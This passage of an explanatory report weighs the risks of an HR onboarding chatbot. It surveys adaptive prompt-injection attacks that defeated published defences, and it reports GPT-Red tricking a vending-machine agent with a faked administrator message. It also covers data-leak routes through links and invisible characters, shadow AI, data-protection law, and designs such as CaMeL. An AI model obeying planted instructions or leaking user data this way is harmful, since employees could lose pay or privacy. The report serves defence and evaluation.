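| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON (second run of the model) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the assistant completed about half as many ordinary tasks with it in place. MELON runs the model again with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and flags an attack if the model still makes the same tool calls. The search method bypassed MELON with text that triggered the malicious action only during the real request.

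Training against known attacks did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to disregard instructions in data, had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo, but the search method raised it to 96 per cent. StruQ, a similar defence, failed in every case tested. Data Sentinel, which hides a secret test phrase, did not stop attackers from switching the model to a different task. The remaining two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, guard against users who ask for harmful content, and adaptive attacks beat them at least 96 per cent of the time. Together, the contestants broke every scenario they were given.

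These attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack. Their search method received each classifier's confidence score, while an outsider emailing the example firm would see neither the score nor the chatbot's answer. The figures therefore show how little the defences add against someone who can practise, but they overstate what an outsider could do without that feedback. A vendor's results against fixed attacks could also mislead buyers. When GPT-5 Mini had no defence, the fixed attack never worked on it, but the adaptive one worked in 75 per cent of scenarios.

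### Repeats and replies in 2026

Later results are mostly similar, with smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences on a small open model. The average success rate was 21.7 per cent for the strongest fixed attack and 41.8 per cent for the strongest adaptive one, and attacks succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time against some defences that had looked strong. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks against nine set-ups that held secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The exception was a set-up in which ordinary application code checked each answer before the user received it, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such code works well when the firm knows what to look for, such as a stored password,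 but it would have more trouble catching a paraphrase of somebody's disciplinary letter.

GPT-Red is the developers' best reply. Nasr and colleagues had argued, from earlier work on image recognition, that training gives real robustness only if the attacks keep improving as it proceeds. OpenAI has now done this on a large scale, and GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack replayed from the Gray Swan contest. It did less well on sets of attacks and scenarios deliberately kept out of its training, resisting between just over 50 and 89 per cent, although some of the failures reflect grading errors.

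Kurakin and colleagues then tried a stronger attacker. They ran 16 copies of a model in eight teams, which shared notes and a list of the best attempts so far. The attackers had to make the target call an unrelated and usually harmless tool in each of 100 invented scenarios. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash each failed in 99 of the 100 scenarios within the full budget of 320 queries. A firm that runs an open model on its own machines for privacy gives up much of the protection that the large developers build in.

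Argon itself resisted attack in 66 scenarios, the best result of the seven models. Weaker Gemini models broke it in none of the scenarios within 150 queries, and the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 broke it in about 3 per cent. A defence that works against today's criminals may therefore fail when they get a better model, and the firm would have to keep upgrading its own.

People disagree about how to interpret this test because its attacks had harmless goals. A model that recognises theft might refuse to steal data even after an attacker has misled it, so these figures may exaggerate the danger of serious attacks. But harm in onboarding looks ordinary. An answer that includes a payroll address contains nothing that would mark it as an attack, and the harmless-goal test is closer to that case than a test built on obvious theft. The researchers also switched off Google's outside filters. In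 a separate test with the filters on, their method broke the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries, which is some evidence that the layers help.

### Two hundred attempts

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* cites a 1 per cent success rate for an adaptive attacker and calls it a meaningful risk. As with the 300 planted emails earlier, if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 200, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

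Real attempts are not independent, as published figures show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, which can be used to check the formula.

| Test | One attempt | Later attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
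| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula predicts too many successes because some situations are easy to attack and others are nearly immune, so repeated attempts on the immune ones achieve nothing. Suppose each attack succeeds 2 per cent of the time on half of the example firm's possible weak spots and never on the rest. The average success rate is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts on a randomly chosen spot is about 49 per cent, not the 87 per cent the formula predicts.

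Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker who could revise after each reply did better than one who made separate tries with the same number of queries. In the Argon test, attacks succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios in the first 150 queries, and in 21 of the remaining 87 in the next 170. The success rate rose as the attackers went on, whereas it would have fallen if they had only been exhausting the easy targets.

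Detection can change the attacker's odds much more. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of alerting staff, who then shut the attacker out. The chance that he succeeds before the first alert is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9 per cent, however long he keeps trying. If he has 20 email addresses and switches to a new one each time he is shut out, his chance rises to about 85 per cent. Blocking a sender therefore helps little compared with blocking the trick he used or keeping unreviewed email out of the knowledge base.

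An attacker can also make most of his failed attempts where the firm can't see them. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office before it attacked the real one. It then faked a message from a trusted administrator, which got the real machine to cut a price to $0.50, order a new item and cancel another customer's order. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of their 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. Someone could refine a planted text on his own account with the same supplier's model and send the example firm only the finished version. The firm's log would then show one attempt, with no earlier failures to learn from. The comparison with spam and card fraud is weakest here, because bank customers notice missing money and report it, but a recruit who gets a manipulated answer may never know.

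### How low a rate an onboarding chatbot needs

A firm can start from the yearly risk it will accept and calculate how often a single attack may succeed. If the example firm expects 200 serious attempts a year and will tolerate a 5 per cent chance that any succeeds, each attempt can have at most about a 0.026 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.95^(1/200)), or one in 3,900. To be 95 per cent confident of a rate that low, testers would need about 11,700 varied attempts without a success. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. That is a very good result, but by the same calculation the true rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent.

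The attempts would also have to come from an attacker capable of succeeding. *RAISED* (2026), a defence paper, tried an adaptive attack program on several protected models, and the program found no working attack against most of them. The paper does not count this as a success for the defence, because a program that never gets a partial result has nothing to learn from. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* similarly says that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is. In a convincing test, the attacker would first break an undefended copy of the chatbot, then be told how the defences work and revise his attempts against the protected one. The test would run on the firm's own chatbot with its filters on, and it would count a wrong payroll address as a successful attack. None of the 2026 tests described here does all of this.

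How low the success rate of attacks must be depends on how much harm one success can do. While the example firm's chatbot can only open help desk tickets and answer from reviewed pages, a rate of a few per cent may be acceptable, because the usual result would be a strange ticket. If the firm let it change payment elections in Workday, one success could cost somebody a month's pay, and even a rate of one in 3,900 might be too high. This rate doesn't count the thief's false set-up guide from the previous section, because the guide contains no planted instruction, so the firm could meet its target for injection and the chatbot could still send recruits to his site.

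## The view that an approved assistant is safer than none

People who favour an approved assistant argue that if a firm rejects a chatbot as too risky, its employees will use a public one instead, often through a personal account. A new hire might paste her employment contract into a free chatbot to ask what the notice period means. Her salary and home address would then go to a company with which the firm has no agreement, and the firm would never learn of it. Security specialists call this unapproved use shadow AI. Supporters want the firm to compare the assistant's risks with those of the unapproved tools already in use.

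### Samsung's leak and ban

In 2023 a Samsung engineer pasted source code for semiconductor equipment into ChatGPT to fix errors, and another employee entered the contents of a high-level meeting, according to TechTarget's *Why conversational AI is redefining your security perimeter*. At the start of May the company barred one of its biggest divisions from using such tools. The Japan Times (2023), citing a memo Bloomberg had seen, reported that Samsung feared text on outside servers would be hard to retrieve or delete and might reach other users. Fortune (2023) reported that employees who broke the rules risked dismissal.

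Samsung said it was temporarily restricting AI tools until it had a secure way for staff to use them, according to KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*. TechTarget reports that Samsung later built an internal AI system with data controls. JPMorgan Chase also restricted ChatGPT in 2023 and launched its own interface in August 2024, according to IBM's *Four ways your organization can lower the security risk from shadow AI*. Neither company has published figures on how many staff kept using public tools in the meantime.

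### What staff do when left to themselves

The best evidence from outside the security industry is a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, run by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG from late 2024 to January 2025. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* that 58 per cent of the employees surveyed used AI at work. As Canale and Soulis (2026) note in *Detecting Shadow AI*, 70 per cent of these users relied on free public tools and 42 per cent on tools from their employer, so at least 12 per cent used both. The survey also found that 44 per cent of employees admitted breaking their employer's AI policy and 61 per cent had avoided revealing their use of AI. People tend to under-report rule-breaking, so the true shares may be higher. If the example firm is typical, about 810 of its 2,000 employees use free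 public AI tools at work.

Bans seem to lead some employees to hide their AI use. In interviews for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), some blind and low-vision software professionals whose employers prohibited AI said they used it secretly. A ban may have affected them more than most, because the tools spared them awkward work with a screen reader. Physicians in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* turned to unapproved AI mainly because their hospitals offered nothing suitable. Canale and Soulis cite a model of AI governance in which prohibition leaves almost as much risk as the baseline policy, though that result depends on the numbers its builders chose.

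New employees may be especially likely to use their own AI tools. In an IBM-sponsored survey, 35 per cent of American office workers aged 18 to 24 said they were likely to use only personal AI applications, against 14 per cent of older workers (IBM, *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?*). Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *How Organizations Use AI* that early-career workers also sent many more messages through their employers' ChatGPT accounts than senior colleagues did.

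Estimates of what people paste vary with the method. The Journal of Accountancy reports a 2025 US survey in which three-quarters of people who used unapproved tools admitted sharing possibly sensitive information, most commonly data about employees. Netskope, which sells software that inspects companies' internet traffic, found that source code made up 42 per cent of the policy violations it detected, regulated data such as health and financial records 32 per cent, and intellectual property 16 per cent. Software recognises code easily but would probably miss a paragraph about a colleague's sick leave, so the survey is a better guide to an HR department's risks.

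### Personal accounts and company accounts

Netskope's 2026 report also measures which accounts people use. According to TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026), the data cover Netskope customers from October 2024 to October 2025. The share of AI users on personal accounts fell from 78 to 47 per cent, the share on company accounts rose from 25 to 62 per cent, and the share using both rose from 4 to 9 per cent. Netskope presents this as good news, but it also reports that the number of users in the average organisation tripled. For a firm that began with 100 AI users, these figures imply the following.

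| | Start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Company account only | 21 | 159 |
| Both kinds | 4 | 27 |
| Personal account only | 74 | 114 |
| All AI users | about 100 | 300 |

The number of people using personal accounts therefore rose from 78 to 141, even as their share fell. This calculation is rough, because Netskope may have averaged the shares and the growth differently, but it suggests that company accounts met most of the new demand without reducing the use of personal accounts.

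*Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* (Gomez, 2026) describes a similar measure that Akamai published in 2026, using data from LayerX, a browser-security company Akamai had recently bought. LayerX's software runs inside its customers' browsers and can see which account an employee has signed in with. LayerX found that 47.11 per cent of AI conversations ran through personal identities. The match with Netskope's 47 per cent is a coincidence, since Netskope counted people. Another 14.39 per cent of conversations used a company email address on a personal licence, so 61.5 per cent were outside company control. A firm that checked only which email addresses its staff had registered would mistake the accounts with company addresses for approved ones.

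Both companies profit from alarm about unapproved AI, and their customers are firms worried enough to buy monitoring. Netskope claims that blocking works, and reports that the average firm used only eight AI applications, up from six, while the number it tracked rose from 317 to more than 1,600. But some use may have moved to devices that neither company's software can inspect, such as employees' own phones.

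The harm from shadow AI is harder to estimate. In a 2025 IBM study of breached organisations, one in five reported a breach involving shadow AI, and those with a lot of it paid on average $670,000 more per breach, according to Canale and Soulis. Firms that do not control AI use may also be careless in other ways, so shadow AI may not account for the whole difference.

### Whether staff switch to the approved tool

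No published study appears to have tested this view directly by measuring the same employees' use of public tools before and after their employer launched its own. Studies of single launches mainly show how slowly people take up an internal tool. *When Less Is More* (2026) describes a company where 14.8 per cent of the staff studied had tried a new assistant by the end of its first month, and many of the others started only after the company made it compulsory.

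In late 2023, Boston Children's Hospital launched a chatbot that could safely handle patient records. Rader, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot*, report that 2,149 of about 15,800 employees asked for access in 14 months and 1,134 ever used it, about 7 per cent of the staff. Applicants had to fill in a form explaining what they wanted the tool for, which gives public chatbots that open in seconds an obvious advantage. Among the few who answered a survey about why they had not used it or had stopped, half cited lack of time and only 5.6 per cent wanted better answers. Some already had another AI platform.

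The assistant also has to do the work people use public tools for. In *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center*, Black, Haberkorn and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,503 conversations with an approved chatbot at Stanford's children's hospital and found that 53.9 per cent were about writing emails and documents. An onboarding chatbot that answers only from the handbook would replace none of that use. For the example firm, the argument therefore supports a general assistant under contract more strongly than an onboarding bot, unless the bot can also do everyday writing.

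### The new store of sensitive text

An approved chatbot also collects text the firm never held before. A recruit may type her account number to ask whether the payroll portal will accept it, or her national insurance number to ask why her tax code looks wrong. She may mention a pregnancy when asking about leave, or a violent former partner when asking who can see her address. Black and colleagues found staff asking their hospital's tool for jokes and the price of Tesla shares, which suggests that people soon forget the tool belongs to their employer.

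Each message can end up in several places:

| Copy | Who may be able to read it |
|---|---|
| Chat history | The employee, anyone with their login, administrators with search rights |
| Application log | Developers and database administrators |
| Supplier's records | The supplier's software and staff, within the limits of the contract |
| Error logs | Whoever maintains the system, including outside contractors |
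| Backups | Infrastructure administrators |
| Analytics | Analysts, and any model they use to sort the messages |
| Help desk tickets | Everyone on the help desk |

The Stanford study shows how an analytics copy arises. The researchers worked from logs with identifying details removed. They sent each conversation's prompts to a language model for sorting, and three physicians read samples. The researchers also cut any thread too long for Excel, so the text evidently went through a spreadsheet as well. The purpose was reasonable and an ethics board exempted the study from review, but few employees asking for help with an email would have expected their conversations to be handled this way.

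The firm can estimate when the risk from this new store outweighs the benefit. Suppose 800 employees type sensitive text into public tools, and 400 of them stop when the firm launches its own assistant. The assistant attracts 1,400 users in all, since many people who never used a public tool will use an official one. If everyone types similar amounts, the launch reduces the expected number of leaks only if a message in the firm's store is less than 400/1,400, or about 29 per cent, as likely to leak as one in a public tool. A well-run store can probably meet that condition. However, the calculation ignores the size of each leak. One intruder could take everything in the store, as the Lilli case showed, whereas text scattered across personal accounts would rarely leak all at once.

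### What each hosting choice does with the text

| | Finished assistant | Own application, supplier's model | Model on the firm's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps conversations | Supplier, for the customer | Firm, and the supplier unless the contract rules it out | Firm |
| Training on what staff type | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Only if the firm does it |
| Supplier's access | Widest | Text in transit, plus anything it retains | None in normal running |
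| Firm's upkeep | Settings and permissions | Also the application, database and logs | Also hardware, model, filters and updates |

The retention terms of a ready-made assistant need careful reading. IBD (2025), the information security service for Dutch municipalities, warned that it was unclear how long Microsoft 365 Copilot keeps prompts and answers. Microsoft says that it keeps diagnostic data for at most 18 months, but its definition of diagnostic data excludes customer data, so this limit does not establish how long a recruit's question is kept. The firm has to set and check that period itself.

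Suppliers can also study what customers' staff type. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, used software to sort 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations by task for their paper on ChatGPT Enterprise. They removed identities, published only totals, and say that no researcher read individual messages. A firm that objects even to this should say so in the contract.

Boston Children's built its own application and rented the model from Microsoft's Azure service. Rader and colleagues write that Azure retains no queries or conversations, that an agreement with Microsoft covers the patient data, and that the hospital keeps the logs in its own encrypted database. This leaves one main store of logs, for which the hospital is responsible. The example firm could ask its supplier for the same terms.

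TechTarget notes that contracts for business customers usually bar providers from training on their text, while many public services reserve the right to do so. The exclusion depends on the account rather than the product, so an employee with a personal licence may not be protected, even with a company email address.

Running the model in-house removes the supplier's copy. The hospital in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* did this, first with 28 physicians for a month and then with 1,028 users, who held 14,910 conversations in five months. This shows that in-house hosting is practical for an organisation with the staff to run it. A firm of 2,000 might manage the hardware but fall behind on updates, and it would have to accept an open model's weaker resistance to planted instructions.

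### Collecting less and keeping it briefly

The simplest control is to collect sensitive details outside the chatbot. When a new hire asks about her bank details, the chatbot should link to the payroll form before she has a reason to type them. A notice beside the text box helps a little, but some people will ignore it.

Software can then redact, replacing recognised details with a label such as "account number". This works well for bank details because an international account number (IBAN) contains two check digits. The software moves the first four characters to the end, turns each letter into a number (A is 10, Z is 35), divides the result by 97 and checks that the remainder is 1. About one in 97 random strings of the right form passes, so the software will seldom mistake an order number for an account number. No such check exists for a sentence like "my son has dialysis on Tuesdays".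 Redaction also has to happen before the application writes its first log entry or calls the supplier, or an unredacted copy will remain.

A short retention period limits how much sensitive text builds up in the log when redaction misses it. If the example firm takes on six people a week and each types one sensitive message, a log that keeps text for 30 days holds about 26 such messages, and one that keeps it for 18 months holds about 470. Backups extend the period, so text that the firm deletes after 60 days can survive for 150 if it keeps backups for 90.

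Keeping chat logs for only a very short period would hamper investigations. After the false payroll guide, for example, the firm needed four weeks of logs to find the victims. It can keep the full text for about 60 days and a second record for a year, listing the user, the time, the documents retrieved and any web addresses in the answer. The second record would identify everyone who received the thief's web address without storing what they had typed.

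The firm should limit access to the full text of chats to a few named people, require a stated reason each time, and record every search in a log that those people cannot edit. Line managers should have no access, because recruits who believe that their manager reads the chat will take their awkward questions back to a public tool. However, some security advice favours closer monitoring. TechTarget quotes an Accenture executive who wants security teams to see prompts and intervene when a risk arises, and Black and colleagues recommend live dashboards of use by department. Counts by subject would serve most of these purposes without showing anyone's words.

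### Data protection law and the EU AI Act

Entering personal data into a public chatbot can itself be a reportable breach. The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, issued its warning *Caution* (2024) after several reports of staff sharing patients' or customers' data with chatbots, which could give the companies behind them unauthorised access. In one case, described by the law firm Alston & Bird, a telecom employee had uploaded a file of customer addresses. The municipality of Eindhoven reported a leak for the same reason (Westhoeve, *AI in the Workplace*, 2026). An approved assistant changes the legal position because the supplier receives the text under a contract that allows the supplier to act only on the firm's instructions.

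The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK keeps in similar form, still applies to the questions a firm stores from its own chatbot. The firm must collect data for a specific purpose, so it cannot freely reuse questions collected to answer employees as evidence of their performance. It must also collect no more than that purpose needs and delete the data when it is no longer needed. Health details have extra protection. Employees can ask for a copy of their data, which is easier to supply from one log than from several.

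A firm must assess the impact of data processing before starting it if the processing is likely to put people at high risk. An onboarding chatbot will usually need this assessment because it applies new technology to employees, who cannot easily refuse their employer, and will probably receive health information. The Dutch public sector has done such an assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Other customers can draw on that assessment but must examine their own documents, settings and log access.

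The EU AI Act's high-risk uses in employment are recruiting or selecting people, making decisions about working terms, promotion or dismissal, allocating work according to behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating workers. A chatbot that explains pay dates does none of these. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, which took effect that month, had postponed the duties for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. The Act already imposes a lighter duty to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

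The firm could later bring its chatbot into the high-risk category by having software score recruits' questions to help decide who passes probation, since that would be evaluating workers. Doing so would probably also breach the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, because the recruits typed those questions to get help.

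## What it costs to limit a manipulated assistant

An assistant useful enough to replace public tools will often need access to an employee's mail, files and records, which an attacker could steal or change. Specialists who expect some planted instructions to succeed want ordinary software to limit what the assistant can reach and do. Critics reply that such limits remove most of the assistant's value. Measured losses range from a few per cent of tasks to all of them, largely because researchers tested different tasks.

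### Dropping to the author's privileges

David C recommends that when a model receives text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, an assistant that has received a stranger's email should be able to do only what the firm would let the stranger do.

In effect, the rule limits the assistant to the permissions that the new hire shares with everyone who wrote the retrieved text. If the new hire's permissions are H and the writers' are A₁ and A₂, the assistant's are H ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂. Suppose the new hire may view her own payslip and open help desk tickets. The HR officer who wrote the handbook may do both as well, so retrieving the handbook removes neither permission from the assistant. The pension provider may do neither, so once its leaflet is in the conversation, the assistant can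 only reply with text.

The software also needs an accurate record of who wrote each piece of text. A thief wrote the false payroll guide described earlier, but HR saved it, so the software would probably record HR as the author and drop no privileges. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that every scheme of this kind depends on such records. Most schemes also trust whatever the user types, although she may have pasted it from a stranger's web page.

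### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Suppose a new hire asks an assistant that can use her mail to send her start date to the pension adviser who wrote to her that morning. Under a strict version of the rule, one outside email, such as the adviser's, disables the assistant for the rest of the chat. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich described in 2025 in *Defeating prompt injections by design*, avoids this by keeping the email away from the model that chooses the actions.

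1. A planning model receives her request and a list of tools, but no emails or documents. It writes a short program that finds the adviser's email, extracts the reply address, looks up the start date and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the email to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. It stores the result in a variable, which the planning model can refer to by name without ever receiving the contents.
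4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a rule for that tool. The rule for sending requires that every recipient may read the content. The adviser has no right to read HR records, so the interpreter blocks the message unless the new hire approves it.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how these tags combine. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted text counts as untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document, and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both.

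Planted text in the adviser's email cannot add a step, because the program was written before any model received the email. It can still make the quarantined model return an attacker's address, which is why the rule on sending matters. It can also alter content that the user wanted to send. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss, where text planted in the calendar can change what the email says but not who receives it.

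The CaMeL paper also shows that a program's actions can leak data even if the program never sends that data. For example, if a program opens an outside web page only when a salary exceeds £50,000, the page's owner can learn from a visit that the salary is above that amount.

Narisetty and colleagues report CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used. No attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded. The assistant completed 77 per cent of tasks with CaMeL and 84 per cent without it, a drop of about one-twelfth. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, so a request that used to cost a penny would cost nearly three.

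### Why one design scored 77 per cent and zero

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 60 new tasks in shopping, software management and daily life. CaMeL completed none of them with any of four models, while GPT-4o without protection completed 53 per cent. Every task requires the assistant to change its plan along the way, for instance when a checkout page requires it to log in first. CaMeL cannot do this because it fixes its program at the start. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this kind of replanning.

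CaMeL's results on AgentDojo and AgentDyn are more consistent than they seem. If CaMeL failed every task that needs replanning and matched an unprotected assistant on the rest, it would lose about 6 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks and all of AgentDyn's. The measured losses were 8 per cent and 100 per cent.

The score of zero may also overstate the problem. *AutoDojo* (2026), another set of tests, leaves CaMeL out of its AgentDyn runs because CaMeL needs extensive rules written for each group of tools. A lack of such rules may have caused some of the failures. Li and colleagues also told every assistant to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which is the usual recourse when a rule blocks an action. Still, a firm that adopted CaMeL would have to write the rules for its tools itself.

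Looser designs let the assistant do more of its work. DRIFT, for example, also starts from a plan, but a checking step can approve changes to it. Three commercial models using DRIFT completed between 27 and 34 per cent of AgentDyn's tasks while under attack, compared with about 56 per cent without protection. Attacks on the protected models succeeded in 1 to 3 per cent of cases. These were stock attacks, which Li and colleagues themselves call relatively weak against the latest models.

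### Lowering the price

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, accept that such protections have cut task completion by up to 30 per cent, but they think earlier comparisons were unfair. Researchers made the protected assistant finish without any human help and compared it with an unprotected one that could act freely. Commercial assistants do not act freely, because they ask for approval before sending, deleting or paying. So the researchers counted approvals as well as completed tasks. These are their results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini model:

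| Assistant | Approvals needed across the test | Tasks finished with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when an action breaks a data-flow rule | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Microsoft researchers introduced FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Like CaMeL, it hides outside text in variables, but its planning model may open a variable when necessary. This lets FIDES attempt the tasks that CaMeL cannot complete. The software treats everything the model decides after opening a variable as untrusted. Prudentia, the new design, adds a description of the rules to the planning model's input so that the model can choose steps that follow them.

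Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a whole text once. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user approves the email and the assistant does all ten, where FIDES would have needed ten approvals. This saves effort but makes a careless approval more dangerous, because an eleventh job planted in the email would be approved with the rest. The researchers assumed that people would stop any attack they were asked to approve.

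Other proposals try to fit more tasks into a fixed plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planning model write a program with branches for what might appear on the screen, before any model receives a screenshot. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) allows a fixed program to call a model for small jobs such as sorting text, provided the answer fits a format declared in advance. According to the paper, some tasks remain impossible if the website's approved functions do not cover them.

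All these systems may look safer than they are. Narisetty and colleagues at the company LaunchSafe note that researchers have mostly tested them against fixed lists of attacks, as they once tested the filters that Nasr and colleagues later broke. Narisetty's team tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about what the task needs. With a small open model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack written with knowledge of the defence did no better, succeeding 2.6 per cent of the time. The team calls this one small data point. It is mildly encouraging, since a fixed rule gives an attacker no score to use in refining an attack.

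### Patterns for a bot that answers from documents

An onboarding chatbot that only answers questions can use simpler protections than CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that all aim to stop untrusted text from triggering any consequential action once a model has received it. Four of them suit a chatbot like the example firm's.

| Pattern | In the onboarding chatbot | What it forbids |
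|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model matches a question to one of a fixed list of replies or links, and software displays it | The model never receives a document or a tool's result |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists the searches and tool calls before it receives any passage | Documents cannot add or swap an action |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call handles each passage and returns a restricted value, which software combines | One passage cannot affect how the model treats another |
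| Context-minimisation | The model turns the question into a search, then software deletes the question before a model summarises the passages | The user's wording cannot steer the answer |

The remaining two patterns divide planning from reading between two models, and CaMeL is the fullest version of them.

The action-selector design gives complete protection against planted text, because the model receives none. But somebody at the firm has to foresee each question and write a reply, and the chatbot turns away a recruit who asks something unexpected. The paper's section on a chatbot for medicine leaflets suggests a compromise in which the model finds the relevant parts of the leaflet and software displays them word for word. The example firm's chatbot could do the same with its handbook. The hidden line in the printer guide that recommends the canteen's soup would appear on screen as an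 odd sentence, and most people would ignore it. Recruits would lose the plain-language explanation and have to combine two pages themselves.

Map-reduce would fix a weakness in NIST's chatbot, where a bad third passage can spoil a draft based on the first two. If the example firm's chatbot extracted the payroll address from each passage separately, ordinary code could compare the results and refuse to answer when they differed. The false guide and the genuine one would have given different addresses, so the chatbot would have told the new hire to ring HR. This works only when at least two pages cover the subject. It would also send people to HR whenever an old page remained alongside a new one.

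Plan-then-execute protects a chatbot's actions but not its answers, so it adds little when the chatbot has no tools. Context-minimisation mainly guards against hostile users. It matters less for an in-house chatbot without tools than for a public one, because an employee who manipulates the in-house chatbot mostly misleads herself.

### Closing the exits

Software can also limit where the chatbot's output goes, whatever the model writes. The example firm's chat page should load no outside images and show only links on an approved list, to close the kind of route for leaking data that EchoLeak used.

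The list of approved links should hold whole addresses. If it held only site names, the model could add stolen text to the end of an approved site's address, and a site that forwards visitors would pass that text on. The software can number 40 approved pages, let the model choose a number, and insert the link itself. A click could then reveal at most which of the 40 pages the model chose, about 5 bits (log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3), and only to the owner of that page.

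The software also has to remove anything else that resembles a web address, since a recruit can copy a false address by hand. It should strip invisible characters too, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an assistant can hide data in them when it drafts an email. The software has to do all this before the browser displays any of the answer, or it will act too late, as Microsoft's safeguard did in SearchLeak.

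A firewall on the server can let the chatbot contact only the model supplier, the search index and the ticket system. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of isolation safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure every new capability. An onboarding chatbot would need little of this maintenance, since it may need a new connection only once or twice a year, while a programmer's assistant needs something new every day.

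### Whether people read what they approve

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that many designs ask the user to decide when a rule blocks an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of whether people read such requests. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming work with its assistant, and partway through each session it replaced one approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

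Anthropic was promoting a classifier to replace human approval, and the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, so the company had a reason to publish a poor result for people. The testers were also working on someone else's code and had little to lose, but they knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. A programming command is harder to interpret than a message about a changed bank account, so 13.6 per cent is a poor forecast for an HR assistant. The decline over a session seems more likely to carry over, because it depends on repetition.

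The same figures show that a tired reviewer adds little. The classifier blocked 937 commands, and people caught only 6 of those it missed. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, raising the rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Evidence from outside the company supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble involving assistants and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the trouble in 105 of them. In 80 cases the action had gone ahead under automatic approval, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases the request showed a command without explaining its effect. Because the paper examined only reports of trouble, it cannot show how often approval works. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, found that many were susceptible to deception through an assistant.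 It recommends warnings that interrupt people and checks that take little effort.

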